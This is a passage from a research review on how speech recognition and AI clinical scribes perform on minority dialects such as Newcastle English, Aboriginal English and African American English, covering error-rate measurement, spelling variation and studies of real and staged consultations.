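A more basic limit is that the volunteers all read single words in the frame "write ___ today", so they could not use dialect grammar or choose local words. The gap therefore shows that voice and pronunciation can cause errors on their own, as Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study also showed using identical phrases. Neither design could have detected an effect of grammar or vocabulary.

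People talked freely in the Newcastle study, so it could detect errors caused by dialect grammar, but pronunciation still caused the most. Even if every replacement of a dialect form by a mainstream one counts as grammar, grammar's share of the errors rises only to about 18%. But pronunciation affects nearly every word, while a form like "divn't" turns up occasionally, so a count of errors doesn't show how much damage a feature does when it occurs. To measure that, researchers have to compare speech with and without the feature. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) did this sort of work in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* and found that the local pronouns "yous" and "wor" caused the software significant difficulty.

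Mojarad and Tang's 2026 study, which has the best design for the question, found a larger effect from a grammatical feature than from a pronunciation feature. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised an utterance's word error rate by 9.7 to 13.6 points in all five systems. Shortening a consonant cluster raised it by at most 3.2 points and had no reliable effect in most of the analyses.

Part of that penalty may be an artefact. If a patient says "she happy" and the software writes "she is happy", the meaning survives, but the WER is 50% because one word was added to a reference of two. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing, and they warn that some of the difference may come from the recordings in which the feature was common. They also tested only one feature of pronunciation and did not test the vowels that caused so much trouble in Newcastle.

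Pronunciation is probably the most common cause of speech recognition errors on dialects, but the claim that grammar and vocabulary hardly matter is based largely on tests that left them out.

### From causes to test material

Testers who know why a system mishears a dialect know what to record. A Newcastle clinic could start from the published list of errors and pick out those that would matter in a consultation: days of the week with a faint "t", "aye" and "nowt" as answers to questions about symptoms, "divn't" in a sentence about medicines, and the names of local hospitals. Each dialect needs its own list, since testing "aye" would be of little use to a clinic in Detroit.

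Volunteers can read a script aloud to test whether the system recognizes a dialect's sounds and local words. Grammar is harder to script convincingly, so some recordings need to be of people describing a problem in their own words. The reference transcript should keep their grammar as spoken, and the tester has to decide beforehand whether it counts as an error when the system adds an "is" that the speaker didn't say.

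Test recordings should keep their silences, because cutting out the pauses may remove the moments at which the software would have invented text. Zolkepli searched for invented or endlessly repeated text in a large collection of podcast and YouTube clips that its compilers had trimmed to speech, and found it in 0.4% of them. The figure was 55% in untrimmed YouTube clips, which were also much noisier.

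## What is known about Aboriginal English, and why is it hard to score?

There appears to be no published word error rate (WER) for Aboriginal English, which about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak. An Australian clinic therefore has no figure for how accurately a scribe will transcribe most of its Indigenous patients. Linguists know a good deal about the variety, though, and some of their findings would make even a published WER hard to interpret.

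### From Sydney pidgin to "home talk"

Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, trace the dialect to forced contact between Aboriginal people and British colonists, who heard the earliest mixture of their languages as broken English. The mixture became a pidgin around Sydney, a simplified language for people who share no other. The pidgin spread north with livestock farming into Queensland and the Northern Territory, where it gave rise to creoles such as Roper River Kriol. Most of the more than 400 Indigenous languages that existed before colonisation are now extinct or critically endangered, after governments long took Aboriginal children from their families and forbade pupils to speak their own languages. Aboriginal English is most widespread in southern Australia, where fewer people still speak those languages.

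Speakers of Aboriginal English often drop an "h" or add one where mainstream English has none. This could matter in a clinic, since only the "h" separates "ear" from "hear" and "eye" from "high". Speakers may also say "aks" for "ask" and end verbs in "-in" instead of "-ing". A sentence can contain two negatives ("never done nothing"), and a pronoun can repeat the subject ("My niece, she did it"). Some words are local forms of English ones, such as "blackfella". Others come from Aboriginal languages. For example, "dardy" means good or good-looking in Nyungar, the language of the south-west of Western Australia.

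Several of these features also occur in other Englishes. Many Londoners drop their h's, and "aks" is common in African American English, so the software's training data may include both. It is much less likely to include Nyungar words. *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* (Rodriguez Louro, 2026) describes autocorrect changing "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, to "Barolo", an Italian wine. Speech recognition has the same tendency to favour familiar words.

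Linguists call the forms of Aboriginal English nearest to standard Australian English "light" and those nearest to Kriol "heavy". Most speakers of standard English can't understand the heavy forms. Experts disagree about whether these forms are one variety or several.

A single WER would therefore depend on who was in the sample. Suppose a system has a WER of 10% with light speakers and 50% with heavy ones. If each person says the same number of words, its WER is 14% in a test with nine light speakers and one heavy speaker, and 30% in a test with five of each. A clinic in Perth and one near Katherine, in the Northern Territory, could need different WERs.

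### Saying yes, and saying nothing

Two conversational habits can lead to errors in a scribe's notes even when it transcribes every word correctly. Hutchinson and colleagues explain that Indigenous people have been known to answer "yes" to a non-Indigenous person's question without fully understanding it, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. They add that many Indigenous people find direct questions awkward or offensive.

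Doctors take a medical history largely by asking direct questions. If a doctor asks, "You've been taking these every day?" and the patient says "Yeah", the ASR may transcribe both lines with a WER of 0%. The language model then writes "taking medication daily", which may be false. The doctor may have noticed that the "yeah" came too quickly, but the next doctor sees only the note. The remedy depends more on how the doctor asks than on the software. Researchers who work with Aboriginal communities often use yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling, instead of a list of questions.

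None of this is a reason to discount what Aboriginal patients say. Most people who say yes to a doctor presumably mean it, and a clinician who doubted every yes would do a different kind of harm. The evidence also does not show how often the habit affects consultations.

Silence also makes Aboriginal English hard to score. In places such as Wadeye, in the Northern Territory, a long silence can be part of what someone is communicating, according to Rodriguez Louro. She argues that transcription systems from universities in the northern hemisphere tend to cut such silences or replace them with hesitation marks or dots. WER counts only words, so deleting ten seconds of meaningful silence doesn't affect a system's score. If the software also invents text during the pause, the transcript has a false sentence where the meaningful silence should be.

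A tester can deal with part of this with little extra work by marking each long silence and its length in the reference transcript and having the scoring program ignore the marks when it calculates WER. The tester can then check what the software wrote at those points, and whether the draft note treats a silence after "Any chest pain?" as a no. How much a pause means will vary between communities, so a doctor in Brisbane can't rely on the example from Wadeye to interpret one.

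### What speakers report

*‘We gotta act white’* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) reports on Indigenous-led interviews with speakers of Aboriginal English about voice-operated consumer products. Researchers presented the results in 2025 at PULiiMA, a conference on Indigenous languages and technology. Rodriguez Louro does not give the number of people interviewed, so the interviews show what kinds of trouble occur but not how common each is.

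Amy, aged 25, asked a device to call her sister, and it called an old boss. Tina, 49, could not get a device to play "Bindi Bindi", a song by the Aboriginal artist Gina Williams whose title is Nyungar for "butterfly". Interviewees described switching to a "customer service voice" or a "professional white voice" to make the products work, even in their own kitchens. In US interviews for *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), someone from the Gulf Coast also described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

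Some of the Australian interviewees blamed themselves when the technology failed. One thought, "maybe it's because I have a low IQ". Speakers of mainstream English tend to blame the product instead. A lack of complaints at a clinic may not mean the technology is working well, because patients who blame themselves for its mistakes may be less likely to report them.

Many Aboriginal adults switch towards mainstream English with outsiders to avoid misunderstanding or correction, and Rodriguez Louro lists medical settings among the places where Aboriginal English carries a stigma. An automated scribe might therefore do better in the consulting room than a smart speaker does at home. But it might do worse when a patient is frightened, in pain or talking mostly to a relative, because switching then takes more effort. If volunteers switch while a tester is recording them, the test will overstate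 the software's accuracy on Aboriginal English.

Recordings also provide some evidence. Experts in Aboriginal English watched more than 100 hours of YouTube videos for a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia. *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025) reports "serious misalignment" between the speech and the captions. Hutchinson works for Google, which owns YouTube, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But he gives no error rate, and "misalignment" could refer to late captions as well as wrong ones.

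The collection contains 776 videos, of which the team classed 510 as unscripted. Only 26 were about health, and together they last about two and a half hours. The team counted someone as speaking Aboriginal English only if the person used at least two features that distinguish it from standard Australian English. This rule may leave out some speakers whose speech differs only slightly from standard Australian English.

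Bad captions can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. Rodriguez Louro cites research from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which people watched a video presentation with either accurate subtitles or error-filled automatic ones. Those who saw the errors rated the speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable. A clinician who reads a garbled transcript might misjudge a patient in the same way, although the experiment did not test that.

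### The missing error rate

The nearest published test seems to be of mainstream Australian English. *Application of ASR to a Sociolinguistic Corpus of Australian English* (2024), a study from the Australian National University, ran excerpts from 20 urban and regional speakers through Microsoft's Azure AI Speech and compared the output with a human transcript. The word error rate was similar to that in earlier studies, and neither region nor gender affected it, but some vowels especially characteristic of Australian English caused errors.

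Twenty speakers are too few to rule out a modest difference between city and country. The larger danger is that a clinic might wrongly take this result, or a vendor's claim that a product handles Australian accents, to cover Aboriginal English. A system can transcribe a farmer from regional New South Wales well and still get the vocabulary and grammar of an Aboriginal patient from the same town wrong.

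Error rates for other minority dialects can't stand in for measurements of Aboriginal English either. African American English, for instance, has different vowels and words, and is represented differently in the software's training data. Its higher error rates make it likely that the software also does worse on Aboriginal English, and the captions and interviews support that. But none of this evidence shows whether the gap is 5 percentage points or 40.

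Google may well have measured how accurately speech recognition handles Aboriginal English, because its role in the partnership includes evaluating ASR models. A special session at Interspeech, a speech technology conference held in Sydney in September and October 2026, also invited papers on technology for Aboriginal English, according to Interspeech's *Indigenous Voices in Speech Sciences and Technology*. The first public figure could come from either source. Until one is published, a clinic's own test may be the only evidence it has. Hutchinson and colleagues want every technology meant for English in Australia to come with an explicit statement of whether it supports Aboriginal English, and a buyer can already ask the vendor for this.

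Better software may also be on the way. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Google, researchers team to teach AI Aboriginal English* that Google was due to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, but that cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay it. Google does not appear to have announced the addition by early December 2026.

*Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google released the model in August 2026 to replace Chirp 3, its previous transcription model. The newer model may not be better for these speakers, because Metzger and colleagues found that updates often reduce accuracy more for minority accents than for mainstream ones. Anyone who had tested Chirp 3 on Aboriginal English would have to repeat the tests on the new model.

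The partnership is also building a dataset of spoken Aboriginal English, which could eventually help clinics that don't use Google's consumer products. The University of Western Australia's *The Language Lab* page lists speech APIs, which let other companies build on Google's speech recognition, among the products the project aims to improve. The university will own the recordings, and the team expects to open them to other researchers if the project's Indigenous advisers agree. But the recordings will cover everyday subjects such as food, fishing and sport. To protect speakers, the protocol also requires the team to delete mentions of people, places and dates that would be unsafe to share. The recordings may therefore have too few of the dates and place names that a medical history depends on, so a clinic would still need other recordings that contain them.

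### One name, two spellings

WER compares spellings, but Aboriginal English has no agreed spelling. It is mainly a spoken variety, and Australia has no national guidelines for writing it. For example, "Nyungar", "Noongar" and "Nyoongar" are all spellings of the same name, and the right one depends on the preference of the community or person concerned. Hutchinson and colleagues think Indigenous people are entitled to keep this variation in spelling.

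WER can count an error even when an ASR system has recognised the word correctly, because spellings vary. If the reference transcript has "Noongar" and the software writes "Nyungar", WER counts a substitution, just as it would if the software had written "nothing". The same happens with "Blak", a spelling of "Black" that some Indigenous people have deliberately adopted.

*CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a set of recordings from Cameroon, shows how hard the resulting figures are to interpret. On Cameroon Pidgin, which also has no standard spelling, the best version of Whisper tested had a WER of 66.6%. The researchers warn that part of this reflects mismatched spelling rather than misheard words, but they don't estimate how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether the software is mediocre, as it would be if spelling accounted for half of the WER, or useless, as it would be if spelling accounted for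 a tenth.

A common alternative is the character error rate (CER), which works like WER but counts wrong, missing and extra letters, then divides by the number of letters in the reference. It penalises near-identical spellings only slightly, whether or not they refer to the same thing, which is a problem for names. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are two spellings for the same people, whose Country is the Sydney region, but "Kukatja" and "Kukatj", which also differ by one letter, are unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart.

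| Reference | Software writes | Same meaning? | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadigal | Cadigal | Yes | 100% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Kukatja | Kukatj | No | 100% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Blak | Black | Yes, but loses a chosen spelling | 100% | 1/4 = 25% |

Neither measure distinguishes the harmless change from the serious one. CER even gives a worse score for writing "Black" instead of "Blak" than for confusing two languages. The same weakness would affect clinical words, since "hypotension" (low blood pressure) is only two letter edits from "hypertension" (high blood pressure).

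### Spelling lists, extra transcripts and written rules

The simplest remedy is a list of equivalent spellings. Before scoring, a program converts each set of equivalent spellings to a single form, in both the reference and the software's output. "Cadigal" and "Gadigal" then match, while "Kukatj" and "Kukatja" remain different because nobody has listed them as equivalent. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to include such a list in their WER calculations for Aboriginal English.

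A speech engineer is a poor choice to decide what goes on the list. Treating "Blak" and "Black" as equal is reasonable when testing whether the software heard the word. That doesn't mean the product may print either one, because a patient who writes "Blak" may care which appears in the record. The team therefore plans to interview Aboriginal community members about how much it matters to them that a transcript matches the reference, compared with other things. A clinic could start with a short local list of the names of nearby communities, hospitals and Aboriginal health services, and the Aboriginal words its staff hear most often.

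Lists work for words that people have thought of in advance. For other words, a tester can ask several people to transcribe each recording separately and accept a word from the software if it matches any of their versions. This handles unexpected spellings well, but it also makes any one transcriber's mistake an acceptable answer. If one of three transcribers mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", software that makes the same error will be marked correct.

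Extra transcripts also make a test easier, since the software has more ways to be right, so Aboriginal English and mainstream English need the same number. Using three for Aboriginal English and one for mainstream English will narrow the measured gap between the groups without any change in the software.

Transcribers also need written rules, or they will each make different choices. Hutchinson and colleagues have started a set, with examples from the YouTube videos. One rule is to write words from pidgin and Aboriginal languages as the speaker said them and add an English translation. The translation is useful to a doctor, but a tester has to remove it before calculating WER, or the calculation will count it as speech the software missed.

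Another rule is to keep the tags that speakers attach to a sentence, such as "unna" and "inni", which work roughly like "isn't it?". Dropping them as filler can change the meaning. For example, a patient who holds up a packet and says, "These are the blood pressure ones, unna?" is asking for confirmation. Without the tag, the patient seems to know already which tablets they are.

Rodriguez Louro wants anyone who produces transcripts, including clinical records, to state these conventions and acknowledge what the system can't represent. If two clinics follow different conventions, the same WER of 20% may reflect quite different performance.

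### When the transcriber tidies the grammar

African American English has been studied far more than Aboriginal English, yet its spelling still varies more than that of mainstream English. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much this matters. They took about 10 hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which also supplied the 2020 study's recordings of Black speakers, and obtained six transcripts of each interview. Linguists who knew the dialect made one, and professional transcribers at the companies Rev and Amberscript made three. Rev's ASR system and Whisper produced the other two.

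Heuser and colleagues scored the human transcripts against one another and found WERs from about 10% to about 20%. The closest pair, at about 10%, came from two orders the team placed with Rev for the same audio, one of which requested an African American accent. The software's WER could change by 5%, apparently meaning percentage points, depending on which human transcript it was scored against.

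A shift of that size can't explain the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers in 2020, but it is easily large enough to reverse the ranking of two products a hospital is comparing if they differ by 2 or 3 points.

Most of the differences that the team could classify were about fillers, repetitions and false starts, such as whether to write "um", and the next most common were about grammar. In its style guide, Rev told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". These two aims rarely conflict in mainstream speech, but they do in a phrase like "he be coughing". A transcriber who thinks the grammar is wrong will write "he is coughing", while one who knows the dialect will leave it unchanged.

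Whether the reference transcript keeps the dialect or tidies it can decide which ASR system scores better. If a patient says "he be coughing", system A might write exactly that while system B writes "he is coughing". Against a transcript that keeps the dialect, A has a WER of 0% and B has 33%. Against a tidied transcript the scores swap, so B does better even though it lost the patient's meaning. ASR systems trained on tidied transcripts may learn to tidy as well. Heuser and colleagues, several of whom worked for Rev, suspect that both Rev's transcribers and its software lean towards the standard forms.

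In Aboriginal English, a transcription error can raise the word error rate (WER) without changing the meaning. If a speaker says "My niece, she did it" and the software writes "my niece did it", it has dropped one of five words, which gives a WER of 20%, but a doctor would lose no information. Testers should count that error when measuring how faithfully the software transcribes speech, but not when assessing whether it endangers patients.

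Heuser and colleagues conclude that a single reference transcript may not be enough to support claims about performance. A clinic could have speakers of the variety write a reference that keeps the grammar as spoken, then score the software against it twice, once strictly and once accepting changes those speakers judge harmless. If the strict word error rate is 30%, a lenient rate of 12% would mean that most of the errors are matters of spelling and style, while a lenient rate of 27% would mean that the software is misrecognizing patients' words.

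## Do the gaps appear in real clinical speech?

The gaps do appear in the few recordings of real patients that researchers have scored by group. But the main American result comes from ten patients, and it compares them by race rather than by dialect. Much of the other evidence on "clinical" speech comes from actors, partly because sharing real consultations would breach patients' privacy.

### Home visits in New York

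For *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), nurses from VNS Health, a large non-profit home care provider, recorded their visits to patients in New York City. Nurse and patient each wore a clip-on microphone. The abstract mentions 35 patients, 16 Black and 19 white, with an average age of 68, but the error rates come from only ten of them, five Black and five white. The team chose the longest recordings that had a talkative patient and little background noise, then wrote reference transcripts for the patients' 860 utterances.

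| System | Median WER, all patients | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 47% | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (Meta) | 91% | not reported | not reported |

Both of Amazon's 17-point gaps were statistically significant, but Whisper's 3-point gap was not. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ronquillo, 2026), a commentary on AI scribes for nurses, therefore overstates the result when it describes all the systems as significantly worse for Black patients. Whisper's small gap is not a reason to use it, because its transcripts were close to useless for both groups.

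These error rates are much higher than those in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study, partly because of how they were calculated. Each rate is an average of the WERs for individual utterances, so a one-word reply counts as much as a long story. Suppose the software misses a patient's "yes" and then makes two errors in a 20-word answer. The WERs are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, although the software got only 3 of 21 words wrong. Amazon's general service averaged 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The 2020 study left out very short clips.

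Short replies probably don't explain the gap between the groups. Black patients averaged 1,215 words in 95 utterances and white patients averaged 971 words in 77, or about 13 words per utterance for both groups.

Zolnoori and colleagues compared the human and software transcripts using a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, social life and time. For Black patients, the counts differed most for words about emotion with both Amazon systems. The general service also produced too few negations, mostly in Black patients' speech. A missing "not" can turn a symptom the patient denied into one the patient reported. The counts are crude, though, because an invented "not" in one sentence can cancel out a missing one in another.

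The gap was reversed for names, including drug names such as Tylenol and Xanax, with both Amazon systems getting a larger share wrong for white patients. However, the recordings contained only 21 medical names, of which the general service missed 13 and the medical version 10. On patients' speech as a whole, the medical version was less accurate than the general one. Zolnoori and colleagues suggest that Amazon trained it on the language of health professionals, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a "medical" model will suit patients.

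It is harder to say whether dialect caused the gap. The team recorded each patient's race but, unlike the 2020 researchers, did not measure dialect. Zolnoori and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 80% of Black Americans speak African American English, but a national estimate is weak evidence of how five older New Yorkers speak, since they may have grown up in Brooklyn, South Carolina or Jamaica. Health could also have contributed to the gap. One patient in the analysis had cerebrovascular disease, which can affect speech, and the paper doesn't give that person's race. With five people in each group, one such patient could shift the result.

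Dialect is still a plausible cause, since the gap is in the same direction as the one in 2020 and similar in size. The study is reasonable evidence that two commercial systems did worse with Black patients in real care, but it can't provide an error rate for patients who speak African American English.

Some of the same researchers have since tested speech recognition on a larger set of recordings. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's general service had a WER of 26% on home care patients' visits with clinicians. The study counted only utterances of at least four words, which excludes most of the replies with the highest error rates in the earlier study, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software improved. The abstract gives no results by race. Nobody appears to have rerun the original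 ten recordings on a 2026 system, so it isn't clear whether the 17-point gap remains.

### Psychiatric interviews in India

Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, scored eight systems on 162 interviews from a psychiatric and neurological teaching hospital. Of these, 54 were in Indian English, 58 in Hindi and 50 in Kannada, a language of southern India. The team recorded them on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. The speakers were 110 patients and only seven doctors or therapists.

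Of the eight systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a WER of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. Whisper large-v3 had 47%, 72% and 99%. Google's dedicated speech-to-text service did worse than Whisper in English and Hindi, and in Kannada it left out most of what people said. A hospital that chose a system by its maker's name could therefore have ended up with either the best or nearly the worst.

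To compare patients with doctors, the team needed a system that timestamps each word, which ruled out Gemini. They used Sarvam, an India-focused system and the best of the four that do. Its median WER was 57% for patients and 50% for doctors. The gap was 11 points in Hindi, 10 in Kannada and 3 in English.

Kumar and colleagues offer several likely reasons. Patients speak more spontaneously, in short or broken sentences, and use more local words, while doctors keep to predictable phrases. The phone's position, background noise and overlapping speech may also affect patients more. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found higher error rates for patients than for professionals.

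Splitting the speakers by gender as well as role makes the explanation less tidy:

| Sarvam's WER | Hindi | English | Kannada | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female doctors | 45% | 41% | 67% | 48% |
| Male doctors | 57% | none | 76% | 66% |
| Female patients | 55% | 48% | 72% | 63% |
| Male patients | 62% | 60% | 72% | 63% |

Across all languages, speech recognition was notably more accurate only for the female doctors. It was slightly less accurate for the male doctors than for patients of either gender. The study had only seven doctors, so a few women who spoke clearly or sat close to the phone could account for much of the gap between doctors and patients.

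Overall, WER was 51% for men and 47% for women, but in Hindi it was 47% for men and 56% for women. Kumar and colleagues suggest that men's lower voices are closer in frequency to background noise, but that doesn't explain the Hindi result. In the English interviews, every doctor was a woman and 52 of the 54 interviews were with male patients, so comparing men with women mostly means comparing patients with doctors.

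Patients without a degree had a WER of 43%, compared with 38% for graduates. Much of that difference may come from language. Of the 60 interviews with graduates, 36 were in English, which Sarvam handled best, while only 18 of the other 102 were in English. The difference disappears among the English interviews, and is 2 percentage points in Hindi and 5 in Kannada.

Sarvam's overall WER in English was 34%, lower than its rates for both patients (47%) and doctors (44%), but a combined figure should fall between its parts. The team may have divided the recordings differently for each comparison, and errors in assigning words to speakers may have raised the separate rates. The direction of the gap between patients and doctors is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

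These interviews are also unlike most Indian consultations, as they lasted a median of 33 minutes and involved only two people. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes government outpatient clinics where a consultation takes about two minutes, relatives speak for the patient, staff interrupt and people switch languages within a sentence. The paper surveys 13 datasets of conversations between patients and clinicians. Only one, the recordings that Kumar and colleagues used, contains real Indian consultations, and it is not public. Jaiswal and colleagues also interviewed four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India. Each one tested its product on its own data with its own measures, so a hospital can't compare the results.

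### Staged consultations in Africa

Researchers who can't share real consultations often stage them. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) contains about 50 recorded conversations in African-accented English, 20 of them medical. In each medical conversation, the "patient" had a card describing an illness and its history, which the "doctor" could not see.

Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 24% on the medical conversations and 19% on the general ones. Three diarization programs, which identify who is speaking, missed or mislabelled the speaker 31% to 58% of the time in medical conversations, compared with 12% to 20% in general ones. The medical conversations averaged about 9 words per turn and the general ones 44, so the programs had far less speech per turn from which to identify the speaker.

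Sanni and colleagues report a drop in performance of more than 10 points compared with native accents, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 20% on all their conversations, about 4 points higher than on a standard set of recorded meetings (16%) and about 9 points higher than on company earnings calls (11%). The topics and recording conditions also differed, so accent may not account for all of either gap.

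Nine language models summarised the medical conversations, once from human transcripts and once from Whisper's. Another model, OpenAI's o1, scored the summaries on criteria such as correct diagnosis, correct treatment and clear structure. With Whisper's transcripts, the scores fell by about 2 points out of 100 on average. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points, while two of the models scored slightly higher. The average loss seems small given that Whisper got about a quarter of the words wrong, but one wrong dose would barely lower a score that averages six criteria.

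Intron Health, a company that sells speech recognition for African accents, supplied the data for this study, and its researchers have since retested the conversations. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025), the same version of Whisper, large-v3, had a WER of 13.5%, down from 20.4%. The retest removed filler words and converted number words to digits before scoring, which probably explains most of the improvement. Comparing a new system's retest score with Whisper's original score would therefore show progress that came largely from the scoring rules.

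The retest also added about 25 staged consultations from Nigeria, which were harder to transcribe. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a WER of 27%, Whisper 32% and Google's Chirp 3 39%. Canary-Qwen, an NVIDIA system with a WER of 1.6% on audiobooks, had 98%. Its WER was only 30% on short clips of African-accented English, so accent can't be the main reason. The length of the recordings may explain the failure. Intron's own product, Sahara V2, had the lowest WER, at 18%. That is plausible, since Intron trained it on African speech, but a buyer would want independent confirmation.

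In South Africa, researchers had five actors read out ten staged GP consultations, some in South African English and some in isiXhosa, one of the country's official languages. In English, Microsoft's Azure had a WER of 7.6% and a small version of Whisper had 11.6%. Giving Whisper a list of medical terms to expect lowered its WER to 7.1%, but the list included only terms that occurred in each recording, which could not be known in advance in a real consultation. The actors were also reading a script, so all these figures are probably better than a real clinic would get.

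For isiXhosa, character error rate (CER) is a fairer measure than word error rate, because one isiXhosa word often translates to several English words. Google's system had a CER of 44%, and Meta's MMS had 51%. Google's system got 97% of treatment names wrong.

Newer systems seem much better. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), another Intron study, reports a WER on isiXhosa conversations of about 20% for both Meta's largest Omnilingual model and Intron's Sahara, and 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. WER is usually higher than CER, so this looks like a big improvement on the actors' results, although the recordings are different and none of them is a consultation. Sahara's WER on isiXhosa clips about health was 19%, but an AI model had sorted the clips by topic, and when people checked a sample of the isiXhosa labels, they found fewer than half correct.

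### What the consulting room adds

Doctors ask many questions that patients answer in a word or two, and ASR is bad at recognizing these short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that software failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. Recognizing short answers is harder when the language changes. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper about a telephone health assistant, gives the example of a Spanish speaker's "sí" (yes) being transcribed as the letter "C".

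The home care recordings suggest that the type of conversation affects accuracy even when the audio quality is similar. Yu and colleagues compared clinicians' visits with phone calls between research assistants and patients. Amazon's WER was 26% for the visits, where short utterances were more common, and 19% for the calls. A test that uses relaxed interviews about someone's life, as many dialect studies do, may therefore underestimate the errors in a consultation.

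The New York patients also each wore a microphone, while a scribe may have to rely on a phone lying on the doctor's desk. None of these studies recorded the same consultation from two distances, so they don't show how much of the patient's disadvantage comes from sitting further from the microphone. A clinic could find out by putting a second phone beside the patient.

*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used 1,108 recordings of real primary care visits and compared speech recognition output with human transcripts for 92 of them. The average WER was 45%. The researchers think this overstates the errors, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about non-speech sounds. They also blame poor audio, but a scribe would have to work with the same audio if the clinic normally sounds like that.

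Background noise can make clinical notes less safe even when it barely raises the WER. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 staged English consultations, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3 and had a language model turn the transcripts into structured notes. Mild, steady noise, like that of an office or traffic, raised the WER only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of notes that another AI model graded as unsafe rose from 14% to 27%.

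Background voices were much worse than the mild noise at the same volume, raising the WER to 30% and the share of unsafe notes to 67%. One patient described an aching ankle, and the transcript gained a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). Jiang and colleagues did not compare accents or dialects, so it is unclear whether a noisy waiting room widens the gap between groups or just makes everyone's transcript worse.

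Illness changes speech as well. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) lists slurred speech, stuttering and the effects of neurodegenerative disease among the things that make ASR much less accurate. Kumar and colleagues add psychiatric examples, such as slow speech in depression, fast speech in mania and invented words in psychosis. A Black patient recovering from a stroke might face errors from both dialect and slurred speech. None of these studies measures whether these errors add up or make each other worse.

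### Patients and settings without data

There appears to be no clinical test of speech recognition on Aboriginal English. The closest for African American English is the New York study, which didn't check whether its Black patients spoke the dialect. There also seem to be no published error rates from consultations with speakers of Newcastle English. The Indian and African studies cover many accents, but they have too few recordings of most of them to show how well a scribe would work for any one group.

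The studies also leave out the patients who would find it hardest to correct a mistake. Zolnoori and colleagues recruited only people who could understand the consent form and talk to the nurse without help from a carer, which excluded many people with dementia. No relatives took part in the Indian interviews. For speakers of minority dialects, there seem to be no separate results from emergency departments, children's clinics or consultations with an interpreter.

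More studies of scribes will not fill these gaps unless they report results by group. Alabbad and Alhoshan found few systematic tests for differences between groups in the health studies they reviewed. Ronquillo criticises a German study of a speech assistant for care-home nurses for the same omission. The developer's staff, who ran the study, acknowledged that the tool might work less well with some dialects and accents but did not measure whether it did. The speakers at risk in that study were the nurses. Where staff dictate their notes, a test that records only patients would miss the speakers the software has to understand.

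## Do transcription errors survive into the clinical note?

Some transcription errors do survive into the note, but nobody appears to have measured whether more of them survive when the patient speaks a minority dialect. A scribe's language model sometimes uses the rest of the conversation to work out what the patient meant, so that "high tension" in a list of long-term illnesses becomes "hypertension". At other times it writes up the mistake in fluent clinical English, as with the man whose "Tuesday" became "Thursday". The outcome depends largely on whether anything else in the conversation reveals the mistake.

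### Repairing a transcript from context

In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025) asked language models to correct transcripts that six ASR systems had produced from 191 staged consultations (25 from Nigeria, 57 from the UK and 109 from the US). The language models received the text ten lines at a time, without the audio. The table gives the word error rate (WER) of four of the ASR systems before and after correction by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

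| ASR system | Nigeria | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.3% → 8.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Correction improved Azure's and Canary's transcripts in all three countries and made little difference to Soniox's. Gemini's own transcripts got worse, so the model must have changed words that were already right.

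Correction also helped the Americans more than the Nigerians. Azure's gap between the two groups grew from about 13 points to more than 15, and Canary's from about 9 to 11. The recordings differed in more than accent, but *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias, describes a similar result in conversations between adults and children, where correction lowered the adults' error rate more. A likely reason is that a model needs correct words around an error to guess the right word, and transcripts of the speakers the software recognizes worst have the fewest correct words.

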